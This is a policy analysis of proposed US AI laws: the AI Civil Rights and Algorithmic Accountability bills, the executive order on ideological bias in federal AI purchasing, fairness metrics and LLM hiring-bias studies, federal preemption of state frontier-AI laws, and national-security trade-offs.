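
The main proposals are two Democratic bills. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act would ban discriminatory algorithms in important decisions and let people sue over them. The Algorithmic Accountability Act would make larger companies study how their systems affect people and report to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Neither bill has left committee. The Trump administration's complaint about biased AI is instead that models push political opinions, and it has acted on this only through government purchasing.

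### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

Some of the language in these bills goes back to the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published in October 2022 and which never had legal force. Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer (2022) presented it as a guide to designing and using automated systems in ways that protect the public's rights. Its five principles were that systems should be safe and effective, avoid discrimination, respect privacy, provide notice and an explanation, and let people reach a human instead.

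An archived page from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP, 2025) defines algorithmic discrimination as "unjustified different treatment or impacts" that disfavour people because of race, sex, age or another protected trait. The word "impacts" extends the definition to disparate impact. Colorado's abandoned 2024 law defined it similarly, and the AI Civil Rights Act refers to an "unjustified differential effect".

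In March 2024 a memorandum from Biden's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turned parts of the Blueprint into rules for agencies' own use of AI. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), a law review article, calls such memoranda "intermediate instruments" because they convert broad principles into procedures officials can follow. Trump's OMB replaced the 2024 memorandum in April 2025. The Blueprint was never binding, so it did not have to be repealed. It disappeared from the White House website in January 2025, according to *On day one, Trump rescinds Biden executive order on AI*, and survives in an official archive.

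### What the AI Civil Rights Act would require

The House text of the *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) covers decisions about jobs, education, housing, utilities, health care, credit, insurance, policing, courts, elections and government benefits. It applies to companies of every size and includes algorithms that only help a person decide.

The bill would also cover the makers of general-purpose chatbots, whom Colorado's new law mostly does not cover. A "developer" includes anyone whose algorithm is "reasonably likely" to be used for these decisions, and an AI company could hardly deny that people use chatbots to sort CVs. The small firm that pasted 200 CVs into a chatbot would have duties too, and heavy ones for a business with ten employees. It could not knowingly use the chatbot for hiring unless an evaluation had covered that use or the firm took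 on the developer's responsibilities.

The central rule would ban offering or using an algorithm in a way that causes a disparate impact. A company would have to justify an unequal effect much as an employer does under Title VII, but the ban would apply in every area on the list. Patients could therefore sue over a hospital model that unintentionally gave Black patients lower priority, which they can't do now under the civil rights law on federal funding. A court would also treat the algorithm as a single practice unless the company proved that its parts could be separated, whereas under Title VII the plaintiff has to show that they can't be.

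For a hiring tool, the testing would go like this:

1. Before releasing the tool, the developer considers whether any expected use could plausibly cause harm, such as a more than trivial disadvantage to people with a protected trait. The employer does the same for the use it has in mind.
2. If a company finds no plausible harm, it records its reasons and sends them to the FTC. Otherwise it hires an independent auditor, who examines the training data and the testing, assesses the potential for disparate impact and recommends alternatives.
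3. The company takes reasonable steps to fix what the auditor found. It then certifies that the tool is unlikely to cause harm or a disparate impact, and that the benefits to the people affected probably outweigh the harms to them.
4. Every year, the employer checks whether the tool has caused harm. If it has, an auditor investigates and the developer gets a summary.
5. The FTC receives each full evaluation within 30 days, and the company publishes a summary.

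The certification is stricter than the FRONTIER Act's benefit-against-risk standard in one respect. Only benefits to the people affected count, so a company could not weigh its own profits against the harm to rejected applicants.

The preliminary check is the weak point, because a company that decides harm is implausible never has to hire an auditor. An employer that doesn't look hard for harm each year could also miss it. New York City's hiring law has had a similar problem, with employers judging for themselves whether it applies. The FTC would at least see each finding, and would have two years to write rules on what companies must consider.

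Under the bill, applicants would get a notice of up to 500 words when they first encountered the algorithm. The FTC would have two years to decide when people could opt out of the algorithm and how they could appeal to a person, so the rights to a human decision are less definite than the bill's headings suggest. The bill orders only a study of whether companies could feasibly provide explanations, while Colorado will require a plain-language explanation from January.

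A state could seek penalties of $15,000 per violation or 4 percent of the company's average annual revenue, whichever is greater. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, 4 percent would be $2 billion. Individuals could recover triple damages or $15,000 per violation, whichever is greater, and companies could not force them into private arbitration. For a class of 15,000 people, the number in the age claim against Workday, the total could reach $225 million if a court counted one violation per person. Companies could reasonably complain that sums this large would push them to settle weak claims. But because individuals could sue, enforcement would not depend entirely on an administration that has told its agencies to stop pursuing disparate impact.

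### The Algorithmic Accountability Act

Sen. Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, and Clarke have proposed a milder bill. The privacy group EPIC (2025) has supported versions of it since 2019. The Senate text, U.S. Congress' *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025), covers many of the same private decisions but does not list policing, courts or elections.

| | AI Civil Rights Act | Algorithmic Accountability Act |
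|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers and deployers of any size | Deployers with over $50 million in average annual receipts, over $250 million in equity value, or data on over a million consumers; suppliers above a lower threshold |
| Discrimination | Banned, including disparate impact | No new ban; companies must try to remove or reduce serious negative effects |
| Who does the testing | An independent auditor, if harm is plausible or has occurred | The company |
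| What the FTC receives | Full evaluations | Summary reports |
| Notice and appeal | Notice required; FTC rules on appeals | The company assesses what notice and appeals it offers |
| Who can sue | FTC, states and individuals | FTC and states |

The company would have to test its system before and after deployment and compare it with whatever process it replaces. The hiring tool with a four-fifths ratio of 0.70 looks bad on its own, but if the human recruiters it replaced produced a ratio of 0.60, women are better off with the tool.

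However, the FTC would have two years to write the bill's rules, which would take effect two years after that. If the bill became law in July 2027, companies might not have to comply until mid-2031, by which time they will almost certainly have replaced the models they use today.

Both bills would leave state laws in place. Whitford (2025), in *US Democrats condemn state regulation preemption at AI civil rights bill relaunch*, describes the AI Civil Rights Act as a minimum standard that states can build on.

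Neither bill has advanced, and both will lapse on 3 January. The Senate version of the Algorithmic Accountability Act has been in the Commerce Committee since June 2025, according to LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025). LegiScan lists 31 sponsors of the House version, all Democrats. wtfvote.us' *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (2025) shows no Senate action on that bill since its referral to the Commerce Committee in December 2025.

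### What the Trump administration means by bias

Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on 23 July 2025. In Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), the bias at issue is ideology built into a model's answers, above all "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI). One of its examples is an AI model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American founders when users asked for pictures of them. (Google's Gemini did this in early 2024, and Google apologised.)

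The order requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Models must be truthful, which includes expressing uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. They must also be politically neutral, so developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor can therefore satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing its model's standing instructions. The order covers only purchases and warns against regulating how models work in the private market.

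The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) presents this as protection against answers that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. The government, as a buyer, can reasonably want that protection. An official who asks for a summary of a historical event needs a correct one, and taxpayers shouldn't have to pay for a chatbot that promotes political views.

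It is hard to decide where fact ends and ideology begins. The order lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" as DEI concepts. In experiments with fictitious CVs, employers have called back fewer applicants with distinctively Black names. If a user asks a model why, it is hard to answer truthfully without mentioning discrimination, but an official could judge that answer to be dogma.

OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) explains how agencies should apply the order. Vendors must provide basic documents, such as an acceptable use policy and a summary of the model's training and known risks, and give users a way to report biased answers. Agencies can also request the results of vendors' own bias tests. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and the memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends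 it. Hickok (2026) objects that the memorandum lets vendors evaluate themselves and requires little scrutiny of existing contracts.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's buying, then softened the language over most of 2026. Its March draft of a standard contract clause named DEI as a dogma. The June draft kept the two principles but dropped that reference (Crowell & Moring, 2026, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*). Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies still objected to parts of it (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final clause, in force since 19 October, mostly omits the term "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan judgements (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contractors now have to make "reasonable efforts"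 to keep answers factual.

The government can still test a model for bias, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses, and can suspend the model's use at any time. EPIC and its allies had warned that undefined standards in an earlier draft would let an administration press developers to change their models for political reasons. The final wording only partly addresses that concern because it leaves "bias" undefined.

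### Two tests with the same design

OMB suggests testing for political bias with pairs of prompts. A tester might ask a model to argue for a tax cut and then for a tax rise, repeat this a few hundred times, and compare how often the model refuses and how many caveats it adds. Testers usually check for hiring bias in a similar way, by submitting the same CV under two different names, but a model can pass either test and fail the other.

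The two sides agree more than their rhetoric suggests, because the order also counts "discrimination on the basis of race or sex" as bias. A model that marks down a CV because of the name on it is biased under the order and both bills. The two sides disagree about models that ignore names but still accept fewer people from one group, and about deliberate efforts to include more people. The AI Civil Rights Act exempts algorithms used only to widen an applicant pool to increase diversity, a practice that supporters of the order would probably call DEI.

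### Why "fair" needs a definition

Suppose an employer uses a tool to screen two groups of 100 applicants. In the first group 50 people are qualified, and in the second only 20 are, perhaps because fewer had the chance to train for the job. In both groups the tool accepts 80 percent of the qualified people and 20 percent of the unqualified.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified people accepted | 40 of 50 | 16 of 20 |
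| Unqualified people accepted | 10 of 50 | 16 of 80 |
| Total accepted | 50 | 32 |
| Share of those accepted who are qualified | 80% | 50% |

The tool's error rates are equal, so a qualified person has the same chance in either group. But its reliability is not, since an acceptance is right four times in five in the first group and only half the time in the second. If *q* is the share of a group that is qualified, the reliability is:

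0.8*q* ÷ (0.8*q* + 0.2(1 − *q*))

The result depends on *q*, so two groups with different values of *q* must get different results. Better programming won't remove the conflict unless the tool stops accepting any unqualified people.

The employer could raise the cut-off for the second group until the tool accepted, say, eight qualified people and two unqualified ones. Then 80 percent of the people accepted in each group would be qualified. But a qualified person in the second group would have a 40 percent chance of being accepted, half the chance of a qualified person in the first. Separate cut-offs by race or sex in hiring would also be illegal under the Civil Rights Act of 1991.

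A third possibility is to require equal acceptance rates. The ratio of the two groups' acceptance rates under the original tool is 0.32 ÷ 0.50, or 0.64, so the tool fails the four-fifths test even though its error rates are the same for both groups. Accepting 50 people from each group would pass the test, but at least 30 of the 50 accepted from the second group would be unqualified.

This conflict became famous in 2016 because of COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will commit new crimes. The news organisation ProPublica found that among people in a Florida county who did not reoffend, the program had wrongly rated 45 percent of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23 percent of white defendants. Its maker replied that a given score was about equally reliable for both races, and both claims were largely right. Later that year Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and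 Manish Raghavan proved that risk scores can't satisfy both kinds of fairness unless the predicted outcome is equally common in each group or the predictions are perfect.

The AI Civil Rights Act bans an unjustified "differential effect" without saying whether that means a gap in acceptances, error rates or reliability. Almost any tool has a gap on at least one of these measures, so companies would often have to prove necessity, and judges would settle the definition case by case. The Algorithmic Accountability Act leaves the choice of measure to each company, which must describe its own measures of success. A company that leaves a harm in place must record why, and one acceptable reason is a "zero-sum trade-off" between the people affected.

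Congress would be making a mistake if it required the same fairness measure for every decision. Equal chances for qualified people seem most important in hiring, while in bail the worst error may be to jail someone who would have committed no crime if released. But a company that can choose its measure after seeing the results will choose the one that makes it look best. Congress or the FTC could require companies to name their main measure before testing and to publish the results for the others as well.

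### What recent experiments have found

Experiments published in 2025 mostly found that language models favoured women, sometimes by a lot. David Rozado gave 22 models pairs of equally qualified CVs for 70 occupations, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and swapped the names to cancel out other differences. The models chose the woman 56.9 percent of the time. If these choices are treated as acceptance rates, the men's rate was 0.76 times the women's, below the four-fifths line. The models also chose the candidate listed first nearly two-thirds of the time, a bias that no civil rights law covers.

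Results on race are less consistent. The 2024 University of Washington study found a strong preference for names associated with white people. Jiafu An and three colleagues had models score about 361,000 fictitious CVs. Women scored higher than comparable men, but Black men scored lower than comparable white men. These gaps could change a candidate's chance of being hired by roughly one to three percentage points. A tester who looked only at race or only at sex could miss this pattern. The Algorithmic Accountability Act would have companies check combinations of traits.

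The test setting may explain some of the disagreement. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found that telling a model not to discriminate worked in simple tests. When they added realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture and an order to accept only the top 10 percent, interview rates favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points. An audit under artificial conditions could therefore clear a model that discriminates in practice. The AI Civil Rights Act sensibly requires auditors to report whether the test conditions were comparable to real use.

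Karvonen and Marks also reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points by editing how the models represented race and sex internally. Only someone with the model's weights, such as the developer, can make these edits.

Human review may be a weaker safeguard than legislators hope. In another 2025 experiment, Kyra Wilson, Aylin Caliskan and two colleagues had 528 people choose between candidates with the help of a simulated AI. Without AI, or with an unbiased one, people picked candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, they followed its preference up to 90 percent of the time. If the FTC wrote the bill's rules on appeals, it could require reviewers to make their own judgment before seeing the algorithm's decision.

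Developers have since replaced most of the models in these studies, so the results are weak evidence about any product on sale today. The studies do show that the direction of the bias can change with the model and the prompt. Supporters of the order and supporters of the Democratic bills therefore both have reason to want regular tests.

### One law or two?

The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out discrimination, and its safety frameworks don't have to cover it. S. 2938 is a partial exception, because its testers would look at damage to civil liberties. One reason the frontier bills largely omit discrimination is that they regulate a handful of developers, while unfair decisions come from thousands of employers, landlords and banks. Politics is probably the larger reason, since the FRONTIER Act has three Republican sponsors and the House version of the Algorithmic Accountability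 Act has none.

Supporters of a single law can point out that the same model can cause both safety problems and discrimination. Outside assessors will already be examining the largest companies, and employers would not each have to find a flaw that had been corrected there. Supporters may also fear that Congress will pass a safety bill, consider AI dealt with, and never return to discrimination.

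One argument for separate bills is that fairness and catastrophic risk require different expertise and evidence. A statistician can measure a gap in hiring from a few hundred applications, but can't measure the chance of a catastrophe that way. A combined bill would also need Republican votes and probably the signature of a president who opposes disparate-impact liability. Rules on bioweapons might then have to wait for agreement on what fairness means.

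Past privacy bills give some support to both sides. In July 2022 a House committee voted 53 to 2 for a privacy bill that would also have banned discriminatory uses of personal data and required large companies to assess their algorithms. The vote shows that a combined bill can attract Republicans, but the bill never reached the floor. In 2024 the drafters of its successor removed the civil rights provisions. Civil rights groups turned against the new bill, House Republican leaders still disliked it, and the committee cancelled its markup.

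Two laws look like the better choice, mainly because a safety law written for about five companies is poorly suited to regulating every employer that uses software. But a frontier bill could still include one modest fairness duty. It could require large developers to run both kinds of paired test, with political prompts and with CVs, and publish the results in the transparency report they would have to issue for each new model. Congress could do this without agreeing on a definition of bias.

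## Should a federal law replace state AI laws?

Congress can regulate AI developers without displacing state law. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act want a federal minimum that states could add to. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. This restriction is far narrower than the ban on state AI laws that the House passed in 2025. A single national rule on those subjects makes sense if it is at least as strong as the rules it replaces, but the FRONTIER Act's July text would take effect later than the state laws and miss some companies they cover.

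### How federal law overrides state law

A valid federal law overrides, or preempts, a state law that conflicts with it. Preemption is express when the federal law includes a clause describing the state laws it displaces. Both the June draft and the FRONTIER Act include such a clause.

Preemption can also be implied. A court may decide that Congress has regulated a field so thoroughly that it left no room for the states, as with radiation safety at nuclear plants, or that a state rule makes a federal one impossible to obey or obstructs its purpose. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), an injured driver argued that Honda should have fitted an airbag. Federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint, so the Supreme Court rejected the claim, even though the federal statute expressly preserved ordinary lawsuits. Listing the state laws that a bill leaves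 alone therefore helps the states, but a court could still find some of those laws preempted.

A federal standard can be a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. The federal minimum wage is a floor, and many states set a higher one. Federal law on airline fares is something like a ceiling, since Congress deregulated fares and barred states from regulating them.

### From the moratorium to the White House's recommendations

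In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. It would have stopped states from enforcing most laws aimed specifically at AI and put no federal rules in their place. In the Senate, Sen. Ted Cruz tied it to broadband funding to fit the rules for budget bills. He and Sen. Marsha Blackburn then negotiated a five-year version with an exception for child safety, but she withdrew her support. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Its opponents included state lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*.

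House Republican leaders tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill and failed. On 11 December 2025 Trump turned to an executive order, which had several parts:

- The Attorney General had to create a task force to sue states over their AI laws.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to identify state laws it considered onerous. States with such laws could lose some of their money from a $42 billion broadband programme, and other agencies had to consider similar conditions on their grants.
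- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.
- The Federal Trade Commission had to explain when a state law that makes a model alter truthful answers conflicts with the federal ban on deceptive practices.
- White House advisers had to draft a recommendation to Congress for a national law.

The order's exceptions for child safety, data centres and states' own use of AI applied only to the recommendation to Congress, so they did not bar the task force from suing over a child-safety law.

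The order did not itself displace any state law, because a president needs a statute or a valid regulation to do that. The threat to funding is also open to challenge, since an agency can't attach conditions to a grant unless Congress has authorised them. A 2023 Supreme Court ruling weakens the argument that state AI laws burden interstate commerce. The Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cramped pens, although nearly all of the pigs lived in other states.

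The lawsuits since then have settled little. In April 2026, the Justice Department joined xAI's case against Colorado's 2024 AI Act, arguing that the law violated the Constitution's equal protection guarantee. Colorado replaced the Act the next month, before a judge ruled on that argument. xAI had also sued California over AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The company said the law exposed trade secrets and compelled speech, but in March 2026 a federal judge refused to block it while the case continued.

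That same month, the White House recommended that Congress stop states from regulating AI development, from unduly burdening the use of AI for otherwise lawful activities, and from penalising developers for crimes that other people commit with their models. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children. The White House also opposed creating a new federal body to write rules for AI, so its plan would have removed much of the states' power without transferring much of it to a federal regulator.

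### What the June draft would have displaced

Section 121 of the U.S. House of Representatives draft would have barred states, for three years, from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Development meant what a developer does before releasing a model, including choosing training goals, training it and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States could still have enforced laws of general application and laws on what happens after release.

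Trahan's office described the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois as "federalized" and other state laws as preempted, but Roll Call pointed out that the draft itself made no such distinction. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) listed AB 2013 as preempted, along with part of SB 942, a California law on watermarking AI-generated images, audio and video. The sponsors had a reason to displace AB 2013, since it applies to a two-person start-up as much as to Google. For watermarks, the draft replaced a legal duty with voluntary standards from NIST.

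The phrase "specifically regulating" appears in no existing preemption statute, so its exact reach is uncertain. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) argues that courts would probably look at a law's effect as well as its wording. He relies on a 2012 case about another California law on pigs. Federal law barred states from adding to its rules for slaughterhouses, so California banned the *sale* of meat from animals that could not walk. The Supreme Court struck down the ban as applied to slaughterhouses, because otherwise a state could impose any rule by describing it as a ban on sales.

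On this reading, a state couldn't keep a rule about training by describing it as a rule about release. Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly have displaced Colorado's new law on automated decisions and Texas's ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. He is less sure about state laws on chatbots and children. They mostly regulate the chatbot's operator, but the operator may have to retrain the model to comply. Trahan's office correctly said that general laws against child abuse material would survive, but that wouldn't protect a law aimed at developers.

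### What the FRONTIER Act would displace

Section 9 of the July House bill would instead bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification of how developers manage that risk, and incident reporting. It would preserve general laws, rules for deployers, laws protecting minors, and states' own purchasing and use of AI.

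| State law | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July text | SAFE AI Act, as outlined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety law, such as California's SB 53 | Displaced for three years | Disclosure, audit and reporting duties displaced, with no end date; whistleblower rules probably survive | Survives, and states can require more |
| Training-data disclosure law, such as California's AB 2013 | Displaced for three years | Survives, unless a disclosure concerns catastrophic risk | Survives |
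| Hiring-discrimination law, such as those in Illinois and Colorado | Duties on employers survive; duties on developers at risk | Survives | Survives |
| Child-safety law, such as Idaho's on chatbots | Uncertain if a company must retrain its model to comply | Survives under an express exception | Survives |

The narrower clause won over some opponents. Public Knowledge, the consumer group, now supports the bill because the change resolved its main objection, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. The advocacy group ARI called the bill an improvement but still objects to overriding state safeguards.

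According to the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the clause "matches preemption to the governance functions the Act occupies". This means Congress would override state law on a subject only where it had written its own rules. That is a good principle, but the Act's text departs from it in several places.

The most obvious mismatch is timing. Section 9 has no separate start date, so it would apparently take effect as soon as the bill became law. Large developers would not need a federal safety framework or an audit until a year later, and the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to set up the channel for incident reports. If the president signed the bill on 1 July 2027, California could no longer enforce its framework requirement, Illinois's audits would never begin, and nothing would replace either until July 2028.

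Section 9 would also free some companies from state requirements without putting federal ones in their place. It bars state rules on these subjects for anyone who builds or owns an AI model, while the federal duties apply only above 10^26 training operations. If a smaller model were unusually good at designing pathogens, the federal law would not require safety reports from its maker, and states could not require them either. The gap also affects some companies above the computing threshold. California requires a safety framework from such a company if it earns $600 million a year and has spent $400 million on AI over three years. Under the FRONTIER Act, that company would have spent too little to count as "large", so it would not need a framework, and California could no longer require one.

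The part on incident reporting is broader than the bill's supporters suggest. It covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" and does not mention "catastrophic risk". If a state required chatbot companies to report suicides linked to their products, the exception for minors would protect the rule for children. For adults, the state would have to persuade a court that it was regulating the chatbot's deployment rather than its developer.

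The meaning of "new" could also be disputed. The clause is aimed partly at SB 53, but California could argue that duties in force since January 2026 are not new, or that a state rule identical to the federal one adds nothing new. Congress could settle this by naming the laws the clause covers.

### California's next law under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act could draw an odd boundary between the state AI rules it blocks and those it doesn't. In the plan that California's officials published in November 2026, for example, it would block compulsory outside verification and wider incident reporting. It would not expressly block baseline safety standards, a cap on recursive self-improvement or a state power to shut a model down, because none of these is a disclosure, an audit or a report.

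California could therefore ban developers from running hacking tests on internet-connected machines, but it could not send inspectors to check compliance. The bar on outside verification covers checks by anyone other than the developer, including state officials. The Attorney General could still sue a developer suspected of breaking the ban and demand its records in court.

A developer could also challenge a state shutdown order on grounds like those in *Geier*, arguing that an order without the deadlines and hearing required for a federal emergency order obstructs the federal scheme. The bill's ban on other routes to a shutdown would not help the developer, because the ban applies only to federal officials.

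### The case for one national rule

A developer trains a model once and sells it everywhere. If California decides how the company must test it, people in Texas get a model tested to California's standard, although none of them voted for California's legislature. This is the best argument for national rules on development, and it holds whether or not state rules are expensive. Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, has drafted a statute that divides authority in roughly the right way. The statute would give the federal government control over how developers design, train and release models, and leave the states in charge of how people use them.

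Supporters also argue that differing state laws waste money and discourage small companies. According to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, supporters of the June draft say consistent national standards would help innovation. Jay Obernolte's office says the FRONTIER Act would prevent "a patchwork of state regulations". Opponents of state regulation often note that state legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025. Most did not pass, and many concerned matters such as election deepfakes or state agencies' own software, so the total is a poor measure of what a developer has to do.

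The three state laws in force or about to take effect impose nearly the same duties on frontier developers, and these duties duplicate one another without conflicting. A company that reports an incident to all three states within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline, and one safety framework can largely satisfy all three laws.

The argument about China is harder to test. A rule that delayed every American model by six months could clearly affect the American lead, but these state laws require no approval before release. Anyone who thinks they endanger that lead should be able to name a model that one of them delayed. China itself has required companies since 2023 to undergo a security assessment before offering many chatbots to the public.

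### What do the cost estimates show?

In 2022 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank with funding from technology companies, estimated that 50 state privacy laws would cost businesses outside each state a total of $98 billion to $112 billion a year. Advocates of preemption have used this estimate in arguing about AI laws. The estimate depends on extrapolating the cost of California's privacy law to a country where every state has one. About 20 states now have broad privacy laws, and many copied one another, so complying with a second or third law costs much less than complying with the first. Privacy laws also cover ordinary businesses that hold customer data, while the frontier AI laws cover perhaps five or ten companies.

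A more relevant estimate comes from California's privacy agency. It first put the initial cost of its rules on automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits at about $3.5 billion, then at about $1.2 billion after narrowing them. Much of that was for cybersecurity, and the rules apply to thousands of businesses, but the estimates still show that careful drafting can remove more than half of the cost without action by Congress.

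Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute looked at a frontier law directly. In 2025 he had several language models estimate how many hours a company would need to comply with an early version of New York's RAISE Act. Their answers for the first year ran from about 1,070 to 2,810 hours. At $300 an hour, the highest would cost:

2,810 × $300 = $843,000

A company that had to do all of that work separately for three states would spend about $2.5 million, or 0.25% of the $1 billion in AI spending that helps qualify a company as "large" under the FRONTIER Act.

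These estimates are chatbots' guesses about a bill that New York has since rewritten. They leave out the cost of Illinois's auditor and any cost of delaying a model's release. But they would have to be too low by a factor of 40 for compliance in all three states to cost even a tenth of that $1 billion. Better evidence should be available soon, since developers have been complying with SB 53 for almost a year and Congress could ask them what they spent.

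The cost argument is stronger for companies that *use* AI. An employer that recruits in Denver, Chicago, New York and Dallas will face four different sets of rules on AI in hiring, and a firm with 50 employees has no compliance department to handle them. Yet both House texts would leave rules for employers in place, so the benefit of uniform rules would go mainly to the companies best able to manage without them.

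### The case for leaving room for the states

Congress has passed no frontier safety law. Three states passed frontier laws in roughly the time Congress spent debating whether to stop states from doing so. Roll Call reported that Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads ARI, called the June draft's preemption a "generational mistake" because it turned a floor into "a federal ceiling". Carson and his group lobby against preemption, but Congress's record supports him.

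States can also try different rules and learn from the results. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that this has been happening, as the strictest state proposals have failed and modest ones that resemble what companies already do have become law. OpenAI accepts a version of this argument. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes the company's plan as "reverse federalism", in which Congress turns recent and pending state laws into a national one. But a national law built from state experiments will become outdated if it forbids further experiments.

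Colorado's 2024 law supports arguments on both sides. Critics can fairly say that businesses spent two years preparing for rules that the state then abandoned. But the mistake affected only one state, and the legislature corrected it without waiting for 60 votes in the U.S. Senate.

States have limited capacity to oversee AI companies. Bullock argues that Illinois cannot run a demanding audit system for companies based elsewhere, because its law relies on general phrases such as "best practices" and the companies pay their own auditors. He also points to xAI, which complies with SB 53 by publishing a bare-bones framework. California cannot realistically demand a better one, but a federal agency with the power to write rules could.

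### Was the June draft worse than nothing?

Bullock thought the June draft was the best federal framework for frontier safety that anyone had proposed, but he also thought Congress should not pass it.

He supports the framework because regulatory expertise takes years to build. If AI becomes a serious danger to national security, the federal government will have to deal with it, and it can't assemble a competent regulator in a few weeks. Even a weak agency would give a later administration something to strengthen. He expects that without a statute, the government will make more improvised decisions like the one that took Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market in June.

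He objects mainly that the June draft would have blocked future state laws as well as existing ones. SB 53 and its counterparts were first steps, and he expects states to pass stronger laws from 2027 to 2029 as the risks become harder to deny. States have found it much easier than Congress to legislate, so the draft might have left the country with a 2026 framework for a much more dangerous technology. He concluded that the draft was "net-negative" as written, but said that exchanging state rules on catastrophic risk for equivalent federal ones would be "a very reasonable compromise".

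This argument is persuasive, although it compares a known text with laws he can only predict. The next state laws might be as mild as the last ones, in which case blocking them for three years would do little harm. The summer's break-ins make his prediction look more plausible than when he wrote, as California's November plan shows.

The FRONTIER Act answers much of his objection. It leaves in place the laws on children, discrimination and training data that he expected the June draft to displace or endanger, and it comes close to the exchange he called reasonable. But it is worse in one respect, because its preemption, in Section 9, never expires. The June draft's preemption would have ended after three years, which Trahan's office said would force Congress to stay engaged. Under the FRONTIER Act, a state that found the federal audits useless in 2032 would have to persuade Congress to change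 the law, while companies that liked the federal rules would only have to persuade Congress not to act.

Trahan's revisions of 19 November would add near-miss reports, corrective orders and a new way of assigning evaluators. These would make the federal duties stronger than anything the states now have, so the public would lose less if states had to give up their own laws. The SAFE AI Act would instead set a federal floor, which would let states keep their laws. That would fully answer Bullock's complaint about preemption and still build the federal expertise he wants.

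A federal floor offers little to people who want preemption. Obernolte supported the 2025 moratorium and accepted audits and federal rules as part of a deal to limit the states. The president, who could veto the bill, has asked for the same limit. Rep. Celeste Maloy's support for the SAFE AI Act shows that at least one Republican will accept a floor, but a bill would need support from several Republican senators.

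If Congress can pass a federal law only by preempting state laws, a few changes to Section 9 could make preemption much less harmful. The section could keep each state duty in force until the matching federal duty begins, and then end it only for companies that the federal duty covers. Preemption could also expire after three or four years, as in June. Developers would then be uncertain about the rules after the expiry date, but they are just as uncertain about the technology.

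Another option is to follow the Clean Air Act, which lets California set stricter rules for cars if the federal government grants a waiver, and lets other states copy them. Carmakers then face two standards at most. A similar law for AI would let one state experiment without creating 50 sets of rules, but it would also let the federal government block that state's rules. In 2025 Congress and Trump revoked three of California's waivers, and the state sued to get them back.

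## Where do national security aims and public values conflict?

The sharpest conflict is over who may limit the government's own use of AI. In 2026 the Pentagon tried to cut off Anthropic for refusing two uses of its model, and two courts disagreed about whether it could. The FRONTIER Act wouldn't settle the question, because it excludes lawful federal activity from the risks it covers. Two other conflicts look easier to manage. Most of the safety duties proposed so far would only slightly reduce the American lead over China, and officials can keep their test questions secret without hiding everything else.

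### Would safety rules hand the lead to China?

American rules bind American companies, so a safety requirement that delays their models by three months gives Chinese laboratories three months to catch up. This matters most for hacking, because the first country to have a model that finds serious software flaws can repair its own systems before anyone else attacks them. A government that believes this has good reason to want to avoid such delays.

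The best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones. According to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led all open-weight models on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis a month after its weights became public on 4 November. Alibaba claims that its new Qwen4-Max rivals Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Comparisons of public models are only a rough guide, since the leading American laboratories have stronger models they haven't released.

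With a lead that short, a duty that slows research is worse than one that delays release. Suppose the lead is six months and every American model waits one month for testing. The lead in released models falls to five months and stays there, because engineers can train the next model while testers examine the last one. But if a duty took up 2 percent of a developer's effort, the developer would fall behind by about another week every year.

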